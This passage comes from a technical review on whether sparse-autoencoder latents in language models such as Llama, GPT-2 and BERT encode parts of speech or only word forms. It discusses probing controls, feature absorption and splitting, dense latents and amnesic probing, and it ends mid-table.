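The first premise holds for most text, despite common exceptions like "that". Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give some support for the second in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, where they note that a significant share of latents respond to a single token or to a few. The third is plausible for determiners. It fails for adjectives if each latent responds to only one form, because Llama's 81 adjective latents together respond to at least 1,845 forms. But a weaker version could still hold, in which each latent responds to a set of similar words, such as nationalities or sizes, whatever their role in the sentence.

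A latent that was active on every word a dictionary lists as a noun would represent a category of some kind, but it would treat "drink" the same way in "to drink" and "the drink". A latent could therefore track particular word forms, the categories a dictionary lists for a word, or the word's category in context, and these three possibilities predict different activations.

| Test | Latents for single words | A latent for words that are usually nouns | A latent for words used as nouns |
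|---|---|---|---|
| "to drink" and "the drink" | Same response to both | Same response to both | Active only in "the drink" |
| An invented word after "the" | Inactive | Unpredictable | Active |
| A rare noun | Inactive, unless it has its own latent | Active | Active |
| A model with random weights | Still present | Absent, unless the word vectors come from a trained model | Absent |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart using ordinary text. Universal Dependencies tags are meant to record a word's regular behaviour, so a latent that didn't depend on context would match them well.

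### Random tags

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They give each word form a random tag and keep that tag wherever the form occurs, so "dog" might always be a conjunction and "loyal" always a noun. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word, so it has to guess on words not seen in training. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

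They tested this on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. Bondielli and colleagues ran the same kind of control on Llama's latents.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on ELMo | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, on ELMo | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, on Llama's latents | 88% | 54% | 34 |

The probe with a hidden layer can memorise almost any set of tags, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The Llama probe is much more selective, though the studies used different tag sets and corpora.

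The macro-F1 on Llama was 0.42 for the random tags. For the real tags, the study's text gives 0.97, but its table of probe results gives 0.78. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because the text also gives the gap between real and random tags as 34 to 37 points. A score of 0.78 makes the macro-F1 gap 36 points, while 0.97 would make it 55.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role. The control does rule out a probe that works purely as a lookup table. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that random tags remove all ambiguity. For example, "love" becomes either always a noun or always a verb, and the best solution is to memorise the tags. A lookup table should therefore do at least as well on the random tags as on the real ones, but the Llama probe did far worse.

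But the 34-point gap is not evidence that context matters, because a model that kept one fixed vector per word, whatever the context, could produce the same gap. A probe trained to tag "loyal" as an adjective will usually tag "faithful" correctly too, if the two words activate similar latents. Random tags also remove this advantage, because similar words no longer tend to share a tag.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes were run on a model with random weights, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. For a linear probe to reach 54%, Llama's latents must distinguish many individual words. Most of these words may be very common, since about a hundred forms make up roughly half of ordinary English text.

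### What the input embeddings already contain

The probe on Llama's input embeddings, which contain no context, matches the probe on the layer 30 latents in both accuracy and macro-F1 (0.78).

This gives the word-form explanation considerable support. The latents' overall scores are no evidence that they carry information about parts of speech beyond what the word itself supplies. The probe without context might score even higher if it saw whole words, because it may have received only the embedding of "weak" for a word like "weakness".

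Equal scores do not mean equal information, however. Suppose each probe tags 880 words out of 1,000 correctly. If both miss the same 120, the latents add nothing to the embeddings. If they miss different words, a probe with access to both could in principle get all 1,000 right. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this into a measurement. With B for the embedding and φ(X) for the representation under study, they calculate

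$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\ \phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\ 0])$$

The first probe receives the representation and the embedding, and the second receives the embedding with zeros in place of the representation. The difference in their performance measures what the representation contributes beyond the embedding.

They applied this to RoBERTa, a transformer that reads the words on both sides of each position. A plain comparison with the embeddings suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The conditional version showed that only the part already in the embeddings fades, while the part that comes from context remains much deeper into the network.

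Nobody seems to have run this test on Llama's latents, although it needs only one more probe. The model itself probably contains something to find, because a probe on the raw activations of layer 30 reached 0.92 and 0.84. Either the autoencoder loses some of that extra information or the probe on the latents fails to extract it.

### Why closed classes look compact

If each latent responded to a single word form, the number of latents in a tag's group would equal the number of word forms needed to cover 95% of the tag's tokens. For determiners that number is about five, and the group has eleven latents. Coordinating conjunctions are mostly "and", "or" and "but", and their group has four latents. Word forms are therefore enough to explain the small closed-class groups, but not the adjective group.

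Bondielli and colleagues see support for this interpretation of the closed classes in their constructed sentences. The determiner group's activity took a single value where the determiner was always "the", and varied only where the sentences alternated between "a" or "an" and no determiner. The auxiliary group had one peak for "have" and another for "had". This support is rather weak because the context hardly varied either in such uniform sentences, so a latent for determiners in general would also have had a constant value after the same opening words.

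Some latents in the closed-class groups cannot be word-form latents. Latent 86665 is among the ten with the highest weights for determiners, for pronouns and for punctuation, and no word form belongs to all three. It may respond to position, like the first-token latents described earlier. If so, it represents determiners no better than a word-form latent does.

### One word form with two uses

Words like "drink" are the most direct test, because the form stays the same while the part of speech changes. Bondielli and colleagues attribute some of the overlap between the verb and noun groups to such pairs. Latents that track word forms would produce this overlap, but the team gives no separate count for ambiguous words. Anyone could compute one from the activations they released by taking every form that occurs in GUM as both a noun and a verb and comparing how often each latent is active on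 the two uses. The comparison would need to include nouns after adjectives and possessives as well as after "the", so that a latent for the word following "the" is not mistaken for a noun latent.

The closest existing result concerns word meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. They checked whether the same latent of GPT-2 small was the most active on the word in both sentences. When "space" was used as in astronauts, the most active latent promoted tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", while for the space between someone's teeth, the most active latent promoted "Layout" and "vacated".

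So in at least some cases, the latents active on a word form depend on its context. Pairs with different meanings were more likely to have different top latents from around the sixth of the model's twelve layers onwards. But an autoencoder that activated latents at random would almost always give different ones, as the team acknowledges, so this trend is weaker evidence than it may seem. The team also, by default, trained the autoencoders on text from the same dataset as the test. "Space" is a noun in both sentences, so a model could separate its meanings by topic without representing its part of speech.

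### Invented words

An English speaker who hears "I saw a blick" knows that "the blick jumped" is also grammatical. A language model has no stored entry for an invented word, so anything it gets right about the word's category must come from the sentence.

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, tested whether BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in missing words, could apply grammatical categories to new words. They took two tokens that BERT had never used and gave each a single sentence, for instance one that called for a noun and one that called for a verb. They trained only the embeddings of these two tokens and froze the rest of the model. They then checked whether BERT gave a higher probability to the token of the right category when filling a gap in new sentences. BERT did better than chance on every pair of categories,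 but it needed an average of 51 passes over the two training sentences, with a very high learning rate.

Kim and Smolensky treat success as necessary for abstraction but not sufficient, because BERT might have placed the new token next to one familiar noun and copied its behaviour. They suggested looking for a whole region of embeddings that works equally well. *Abstraction via exemplars?* (Misra and Kim, 2023) did this. Misra and Kim plotted 500 unambiguous words per category in two dimensions and found that the invented words moved towards the right region during training. They then picked random points in each region, converted them back into embeddings and ran the same test without training.

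| Pair | Accuracy after training on two sentences | Accuracy of random points from the regions |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% | 89% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% | 93% |

Chance is 50%. Two coordinates were enough to make BERT treat a meaningless token largely as a member of its category, which is hard to explain if the model only has a separate entry for each word. This is evidence for clustering and for some use of the clusters. But the category here is a property of the word's fixed embedding, so the result fits the middle column of the table at the start of this section at least as well as the last column.

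Other work suggests that models' knowledge of categories does not depend on the particular word. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) taught models the gender of invented French nouns from their articles, and the models then predicted the correct agreement on adjectives and participles. In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024), small language models predicted from context whether a missing word should be a noun or a verb, with over 90% accuracy.

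None of these studies used an autoencoder. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes a suitable English treebank for such a test, in which invented words, drawn from 1,361 forms, replace real ones of the same part of speech. Running its sentences through Llama would show whether the noun group is active on an invented noun. Llama's tokeniser would split most of these words, and the first piece would often be uninformative. If activity on such a piece still matched the word's part of speech, it would have to come mainly from the preceding context.

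### Whether classes or single words come first in training

The order in which a model learns can also help show whether latents track categories or word forms. If a category were only a collection of entries for single words, we would expect a model to learn the words first and the behaviour they share later.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small through 450 training checkpoints. They compared verbs like "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with verbs of motion like "go" and "walk", which take a place. For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions for the word after "to the", then measured how much the averages differed between each pair of verbs. The two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two other classes, both used with "with", the two changes began at the same time.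 In a baseline that only counted the words near each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared first.

This suggests that GPT-2 learns something about a class of verbs before it learns much about the individual verbs. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), a reply from August, disputes this inference, arguing that models which store only examples can appear to learn in the same order. The classes are also subdivisions of verbs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model has a category for verbs as a whole.

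### Rare words

A latent for a single word can enter the adjective group only if that word occurs in the training portion of GUM. Adjectives that occur only in the test portion therefore provide a rough test, even without a separate score.

About half of the word forms in a corpus usually occur only once, which would be about 1,340 forms for GUM's adjectives. Dividing this by the 16,637 adjective tokens gives 8%, a standard estimate of how often the next adjective will be a new form. The adjective group was inactive on only 5.6% of the adjectives in the test portion. Even if all of those were new forms, the group would still have been active on about 30% of the new forms.

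So at least some of the latents are active on words that weren't used to select them. This doesn't show that they are adjective latents, because they may also be active on many nouns, or they may respond to a word's first token, which a rare word often shares with common ones. For example, a latent for "un" would be active on many adjectives that don't appear in GUM's training portion.

Probes on ELMo give similar results. Hewitt and Liang reduced the number of training sentences from 39,832 to 4,000 and to 400, and found that a smaller training set could make probes more selective with little loss of accuracy on the real tags. Probes need fewer examples to learn real tags than random ones, presumably because what they learn from one word applies to others.

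### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

An autoencoder can learn a latent for "the" even from a transformer with random weights. Every "the" starts from the same vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward, along with whatever the random layers add. The autoencoder can find this recurring pattern and assign a latent to it.

Heap and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model label a sample of latents and tested how well the labels predicted where each latent was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for smaller models. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control that used fresh random noise as the embedding for each occurrence of a token, so that even two occurrences of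 "the" had unrelated embeddings.

A latent with a clear, accurate label may therefore reflect the text and not anything the model has learned. This applies to closed classes such as determiners, since an untrained Llama might well yield a compact group of latents for "the", "a" and a few others.

The latents of the trained and random models did differ in how widely their activity spread over different tokens, which the team measured using entropy. A latent active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy tended to be low in the random models, with latents active on one or a few tokens, but it rose from layer to layer in the trained models. Latents in later layers of a trained model are thus less likely to be tied to one word form, which weakens the second premise for layer 30 of Llama. The measure can't identify grammar, though,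 since a latent for animals could spread over as many tokens as a latent for nouns. Sun and colleagues' latents for "meaningful words" are better evidence about grammar, because they respond to a broad class of words that no single form or topic defines.

Repeating the Llama analysis on two of Heap and colleagues' randomised models would be a good test for parts of speech. In one, all the weights are random, so the vectors for "loyal" and "faithful" have nothing in common. The other keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the rest. The word-form explanation predicts small closed-class groups in both, but an adjective group of about 81 latents should disappear in the fully random model. If that group survived in the model with trained embeddings, those embeddings would be enough to produce it, and it would not be evidence that Llama works out parts of speech from context.

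*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a complementary test that leaves the language model intact and fixes the autoencoder's encoder or decoder directions at random values before training. If random directions gave equally compact groups, the compactness would not be evidence that the autoencoder had found directions the language model uses for parts of speech.

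## Why one category is spread over many latents

Bondielli and colleagues needed about 81 latents to cover Llama's adjectives, and no single latent dominated their probe's weights. Llama may have no single direction for adjectives. Or it may have one that the autoencoder splits up, because its training rewards having few active latents rather than matching grammatical categories. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by looking only at the latents.

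### A direction that no latent matches

When Bondielli and colleagues trained their probe on Llama's raw activations at layer 30, without the autoencoder, it tagged 92% of words correctly, compared with 88% for the latents. A linear probe has one list of weights per tag, so each tag has a direction in the raw activations that helps pick out its words, even though no latent matches the tag. The lack of a single latent for a category therefore doesn't show that the category lacks a single direction.

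The study describes this baseline only as a probe that takes the raw activations as input instead of the latents. It doesn't specify whether the probe was a separate yes-or-no classifier for each tag or a single classifier over all 17. With a single classifier, a word counted as an adjective when its adjective score was higher than the other 16, so the boundary around adjectives could have up to 16 flat sides, while a latent's boundary has only one. A yes-or-no probe on the raw activations would be a fairer comparison with a single latent.

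It is also unclear which latents the 88% refers to. The study says the latents did comparably well with about eight times fewer features, which fits the 498 selected latents against 4,096 dimensions. But elsewhere it reports 87% for the classifier on those 498. Both scores are lower than the raw activations' score.

The probe's directions may not be units that Llama uses. As with the latents, much of the probe's success probably comes from recognising words. With 4,096 weights per tag, a probe on raw activations can easily memorise common words, and the team ran the random-tag control only on the latents.

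Probes normally do worse on latents than on raw activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and shifted test data. In all four settings, probes on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on raw activations, though they did better on some datasets. Some of the missing information may be in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Engels and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that a linear function of the activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in this error, so it isn't just noise. Training a part-of-speech probe on Llama's reconstruction error would show how much grammatical information the autoencoder leaves out.

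### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that a latent in a small autoencoder often has several narrower counterparts in a larger one, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Their small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger one had separate latents for the digits, the letters and ordinary text encoded in base64.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To count such cases, they trained a probe on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They recorded a split whenever one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second latent raised it by about 0.08 for "L", while no additional latent raised it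 by as much as 0.01 for "N". Sparser autoencoders had more splits.

The number of adjective latents, 81, depends on the width of the autoencoder as well as on Llama, so it is not an estimate of how many kinds of adjective Llama distinguishes. Bondielli and colleagues used only one width, and a narrower autoencoder on the same layer might need far fewer latents. There is also no reason to expect the number to settle as autoencoders get wider. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an ideal autoencoder with an L1 penalty and unlimited width would keep dividing the data until every distinct direction in it had its own latent.

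### Absorption

Splitting replaces a broad latent with narrower ones that together cover the same cases. In absorption, the broad latent remains but misses some of its cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption in terms of sets, as the failure of a general property's latent to fire on some cases of a narrower property that the general one includes.

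Suppose Llama does have a direction **a** for adjectives and another, **r**, for the word "red". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, so the activation on "red" is **a** + **r**. The autoencoder has an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length 1, a constraint that stops training from evading the penalty by making the latents small and the decoder directions long. There are two ways to rebuild "red" without error:

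$$\underbrace{1\cdot \mathbf{a} + 1\cdot \mathbf{r}}_{\text{penalty } 1+1=2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{2}\cdot \frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{r}}{\sqrt{2}}}_{\text{penalty } \sqrt{2}\,\approx\,1.41}$$

The second way uses one latent whose direction merges "adjective" with "red". Training favours it because it has a lower sparsity penalty, but the adjective latent then has to be inactive on "red". Its encoder can achieve this by using the direction **a** − **r**, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "red" but 1 on "loyal", as long as "loyal" has no component along **r**. Someone looking through examples would see the latent active on "loyal", "weary" and "damp", and would probably call it an adjective latent without noticing that it misses "red".

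Absorption can reduce the number of active latents in the same way for every adjective common enough to have its own latent. If absorption explains the Llama results, any general adjective latent that remains should be active mostly on rare adjectives, the opposite of what we would expect from a latent that tracks a few common word forms.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this. They consider two orthogonal properties, of which the narrower one never occurs without the broader, and let a number δ between 0 and 1 set how much of the broader direction the narrower latent takes over. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the expected penalty is

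$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

where p₁₁ is the probability that both properties are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the broader one is. The penalty falls as δ rises, however rare the narrower property is, so long as it occurs at all. In their version the merged decoder direction grows longer than 1, which is why the penalty on "red" would fall from 2 to 1 and not to 1.41. With lengths fixed at 1, it becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls all the way.

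The proof compares solutions within one family and doesn't show that training will reach the solution with the lowest loss. To test what training does, the team trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four properties. The autoencoder learned one latent for each property when the properties occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one property occurred only together with another. They found the same pattern on slightly larger artificial data with a variant of top-k, which has no L1 penalty. Fixing the number of active latents has much the same effect as a penalty, because merging two latents into one frees a place for another.

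Real words rarely fit the assumption that the narrower property always implies the broader one. "Light", for example, can be an adjective, a noun or a verb. In a further test, the narrower property occurred without the broader one 5% of the time, and absorption was only partial, with the broader latent at 0.67 instead of 1. An adjective latent should therefore miss unambiguous adjectives more completely than ambiguous ones. The Llama study's coverage score would not detect partial absorption, because it counts a latent as active at any value above zero.

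### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a token, which is easy to check. A latent at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B was active on most tokens starting with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but not on " short". A latent for the word "short" was active there instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for initial "s", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

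The team then asked Gemma for the word's first letter and switched latents off one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent harmed the answer far more than switching off any other. After they removed that latent's component along the "s" direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model used information about the first letter, but the latent that seemed to represent it did not activate.

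They tested several hundred autoencoders, including top-k ones on Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in all of them. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably understates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

No one seems to have measured absorption for parts of speech. First letters are close to an ideal case because a token's first letter never changes with context. The team's method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point attention has copied the letter to the position where the model will answer, so it would not work at layer 30 of Llama. The team proposes an alternative that should work there, measuring how much each active latent adds along the probe's direction.

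### Why the artificial grammar could escape it

In an ideal autoencoder, a general latent cannot coexist with a narrower one that is active only when the general one is. This follows from a condition that Dorrell derives for any two latents. One latent's values are shifted so that their mean over all tokens is zero, then rescaled so that the lowest possible value is −1. On the tokens where the other latent is off, the range of these values must include the negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions. When the adjective latent is off, the "red" latent is always off too, so the range contains only −1. The cosine would then have to be 1, and the two directions would be identical.

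Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories have stable latents, whatever the angles between them, if each category is absent from at least half of the data. Parts of speech meet this condition, since each word has one tag and no tag covers half of the tokens. Nouns and verbs therefore don't destabilize each other's latents. The instability comes from latents for narrower properties, and an autoencoder with 131,072 latents has room for many of them.

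This suggests an explanation for the difference between the two central studies that doesn't require the language models to differ. Menon and colleagues' autoencoders could keep 128 latents active for an activation of 128 dimensions, so there was no need to save one by merging "adjective" with a particular word. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions and far more to represent, and its autoencoder probably keeps fewer than 200 latents active, so saving one matters more. Even if both models had an adjective direction, only Menon and colleagues' autoencoders would be likely to give it a latent of its own. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues found that the first-letter latents of sparser autoencoders had high precision and low recall, while those of less sparse ones had low precision and high recall.

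Retraining the small autoencoder with, say, four active latents would test this explanation. If it is right, the adjective latent should stop activating on particular adjectives. Dorrell's theory applies less directly to Llama because it assumes an L1 penalty and an encoder that always finds the best latents, while Llama's autoencoder uses top-k and a simple encoder.

Another test would be to change the training objective. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to objectives that measure sparsity one activation at a time. It reports that adding a term that rewards consistency across activations reduces both without harming reconstruction. If an autoencoder trained this way on Llama needed only a few latents for adjectives, most of the spread would have come from the original autoencoder.

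### The frequency argument

Nouns make up 16.5% of the tokens in GUM's training portion and verbs 10.5%, so a latent that matched either category exactly would be dense. Since training rewards sparsity, one might expect it to prevent such latents and split each category across several narrower ones.

The frequency argument doesn't work as it stands, because an L1 penalty applies the same rate to each unit of activity whether the latent is common or rare. If nouns have a component of strength 1 and λ is 0.1, leaving that component out adds 1 to the loss at every noun, while representing it adds about 0.1. A noun latent therefore reduces the total loss more when nouns are more common. The penalty discourages activating a *second* latent on a token where a single narrower one could represent both components. So a category's frequency matters much less than whether its words have latents of their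 own, which is the argument from absorption.

Its prediction that the most common categories will be the most fragmented also fails for Llama. Adjectives make up 6.5% of tokens but need more latents than nouns or verbs. Punctuation makes up 13.8% of tokens, so a latent that fired on all of it would be dense, yet a single latent dominates the punctuation probe.

Dense latents are common. Sun and colleagues examined them at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and found that one broad class of content words predicted them better than single tags did, which seems at first to support the frequency argument. Nouns and proper nouns together also predicted them fairly well.

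But the AUC of about 0.8 for content words is a weaker match than it sounds. When a tag predicts whether a latent is active, the AUC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{content word} \mid \text{active}) + P(\text{not a content word} \mid \text{silent})\Big]$$

where a content word is any noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or adverb. In GUM, that class makes up 44% of the tokens. A latent active on 10% of all tokens, all of them content words, would score 0.81 while missing more than three quarters of the class. A perfect noun latent would score 0.84, though it would also score 1 for nouns alone, and the poor results for single tags count against that. Sun and colleagues found that the latents related to parts of speech mostly had densities just above 5% or 10%. A latent for all content words would have to be active on about 44% of tokens. It seems more accurate to say that these latents favour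 content words than that they represent the class.

### Are dense latents real?

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They trained a top-k autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense latents. The result was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

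So the dense latents reflect something in the activations. The control is not quite equivalent, since directions active on so many tokens probably account for more of the activations' variation than the same number of sparse ones. The test also provides little evidence about parts of speech, because the latents that favour content words are in early layers. At layer 25, many dense latents relate to the first letter of the next token or the model's uncertainty about it.

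Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The team compared each latent with every other latent, multiplying the cosine between their encoder weights by the cosine between their decoder directions. Each latent's score was its highest product. An exactly opposite pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

A latent cannot be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from its average. At layer 2, one latent in such a pair was active on words with a lot of meaning, and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". This looks more like a scale than two categories, and it groups names with "the", although they belong to different grammatical categories.

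Dorrell derives opposed pairs of latents from the training objective alone, using data that vary along a single line. The line is in Gemma's activations and the autoencoder splits it into two latents, which fits the retraining test. Sun and colleagues add that the latents may not line up with the model's own directions, because dense properties occur together so often that many different mixtures of them reconstruct the activations equally well. For example, Gemma could have a direction for verbs that the dense latents mix with something else. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

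### Categories with more than one dimension

Llama may also have no single direction for adjectives. In the artificial grammar, the activations for each part of speech formed a cluster. A cluster can vary in many directions, and an autoencoder then needs several latents to cover it.

The same two-dimensional property can have 4, 10 or 32 latents, depending on the training settings. Suppose the property's values lie on a circle of radius 1, as the days of the week roughly do, and only one latent may be active at a time. A latent whose direction differs from a point's by an angle φ leaves a squared error of sin²φ, so an autoencoder needs 10 latents to keep the error at or below 10% everywhere on the circle, and 32 to keep it at or below 1%. If two latents may be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, one for each direction along each axis.

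Shi and colleagues describe a natural example, in which a language model represents a character count along a curve. They note that approximating a curve more closely may take more latents, but that curvature alone doesn't mean some error will remain however many latents are used. For parts of speech, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Nobody seems to have shown that the activations of adjectives, or of any other tag, form a curve or fill a small subspace in a large language model.

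### Words at the edges

Part-of-speech tags are all-or-nothing, but the tests linguists use to assign them often give conflicting results. Three common tests for English adjectives are whether a word can stand before a noun, after "is" and after "very".

| Word | Before a noun | After "is" | After "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | the old wall | the wall is old | very old |
| afraid | no | the guest is afraid | very afraid |
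| main | the main wall | no | no |
| stone | the stone wall | the wall is stone | no |

"Stone" is a noun, yet it passes more of these tests than "main" does. Linguists disagree about whether such words show that membership in a category is a matter of degree or only that sharply defined categories have some atypical members.

A single direction can represent graded membership. "Old" might have a large component along the adjective direction and "main" a small one. Graded membership would then explain some of a probe's errors, but not why adjectives need dozens of latents. A better explanation is that the tests for adjectives disagree. To predict text, a model has to learn that "afraid" rarely comes before a noun and that "main" rarely follows "very". It could represent these patterns separately, without any direction for what adjectives have in common, and a probe could still add them up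 into something close to the part-of-speech tag.

The overlaps in Llama are only weak evidence for graded categories. For example, the latents for subordinating conjunctions overlap with those for prepositions, and the classifier's precision for these conjunctions was only 0.66. Bondielli and colleagues point to words such as "after" and "since", which belong to both classes. But "after" is a preposition in "after lunch" and a conjunction in "after we ate", and Llama processes "after" without access to the next word. The overlap could therefore reflect uncertainty about which of two discrete categories applies, rather than a graded boundary between them.

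### Comparing the decoder directions

The explanations make different predictions about the decoder directions of Llama's 81 adjective latents, which anyone can compute from the published weights.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in the decoder directions |
|---|---|
| Llama has one adjective direction and the autoencoder absorbed it | Most share one component and otherwise have little in common |
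| Adjectives vary within a small subspace | Most lie close to the same few dimensions |
| Llama represents separate habits or kinds of adjective | Several groups, with no component common to all |

The shared component would have to come from different words than the ones it is tested on. Otherwise a latent for "red" could match it only because "red" helped define it. One could use half of the adjectives to calculate the average difference between adjectives and other words, then measure how closely the latents for the other half align with that difference. At layer 30, even a clear result might reflect the prediction that a noun comes next rather than the adjective itself, so it would be worth repeating the comparison at layer 15 and on adjectives that end a sentence.

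## Whether language models use grammatical latents when they generate

Comparing decoder directions would show how Llama's adjective latents are arranged, but testing whether any of them are necessary for Llama to write a grammatical sentence requires changing them while the model runs and examining its output. Menon and colleagues did this for their artificial grammar and found that changing the latent that best matched adjectives had no effect. In models of natural language, most such experiments concern grammatical number, and a few concern gender or tense. These properties can vary among words of the same part of speech. "Dog" and "dogs" differ in number, but both are nouns, so a model could use a latent for the plural without having one for nouns.

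### Three ways to intervene

Ablation sets a latent to zero, or to its average over many sentences, which removes its contribution. Clamping, which Menon and colleagues used, usually holds a latent at a high value, even on words where it would normally be inactive. The most drastic method removes every direction from which a linear probe could recover the property, regardless of which latents represent it.

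| Intervention | What a predicted change in output suggests | What no change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a latent | The model normally relies on its contribution | The model ignores it, or other latents supply the same information |
| Clamping a latent at a high value | Later layers can respond to its direction | Later layers ignore its direction, or the change was too small |
| Removing every linear trace | The model needs something in the removed directions | Later layers don't need the property at that point, or read it in a nonlinear form |

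Clamping a latent can change a model's output even if the model never uses that latent's direction when processing ordinary text. A milder form of clamping, often called patching, sets the latent to its value in a matching sentence. For example, an experimenter might record the latent's value on "dogs" and use that value on "dog". This at least keeps the latent within its normal range.

### Removing part of speech from BERT

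The clearest intervention on part of speech itself is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT needs part of speech to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from BERT's activations, and then projected the activations onto the subspace that this classifier cannot see. If W holds the classifier's weights and h is an activation, the projection P satisfies

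$$W P h = 0$$

A new classifier can usually still partly predict the tag from what is left, so they repeated the procedure until no classifier beat always guessing the most common tag by more than one point. For 12 coarse tags, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions. They then passed the altered activation to BERT's output layer and checked whether BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

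| Tags removed | Word visible to BERT? | Accuracy before | After removing the tags | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 coarse tags | Yes | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| 45 fine tags | Yes | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| 12 coarse tags | No | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| 45 fine tags | No | 57.0% | 6.0% | 24.7% |

The tests with a hidden word are more informative, since BERT only has to copy a visible one. In these tests, removing the coarse tags lowered BERT's accuracy by almost 24 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 2. The results for fine tags are harder to interpret because the procedure removed 675 of the 768 dimensions in the hidden-word test, and even the random version cut accuracy by more than half.

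The team also found that BERT contains information it doesn't seem to need at this stage. A probe could detect with 85% accuracy whether a visible word began a phrase (guessing would get 59%), yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties they tested, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would harm word prediction.

These figures are good evidence that the final prediction depends on the directions that separate parts of speech, but weaker evidence that BERT has parts of speech as categories. The last activation mainly encodes which word to predict, and a word's identity largely determines its part of speech. If BERT had only a separate direction for each word, the classifier could still identify parts of speech by adding those directions together, and removing what it found would make the individual words harder to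 predict. This objection is weaker at earlier layers, where BERT still has to process the activation.

A second control has a similar weakness. Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct tag and retrained the output layer, reasoning that accuracy should recover if part of speech was what they had removed. For hidden words, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. But the correct tags added information BERT didn't fully have before, since a probe on the original activations got only 84% of them right. This extra information could have concealed other damage.

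Later work has made the removal more precise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure with two alternatives. Mean projection removes only the directions along which the categories' average activations differ. LEACE removes every linear trace of a property while changing the activations as little as possible. The three methods gave very different results in one of the tests on hidden words.

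| Method | Accuracy after removing the property | Accuracy after the random control |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 17.0% | 9.2% |
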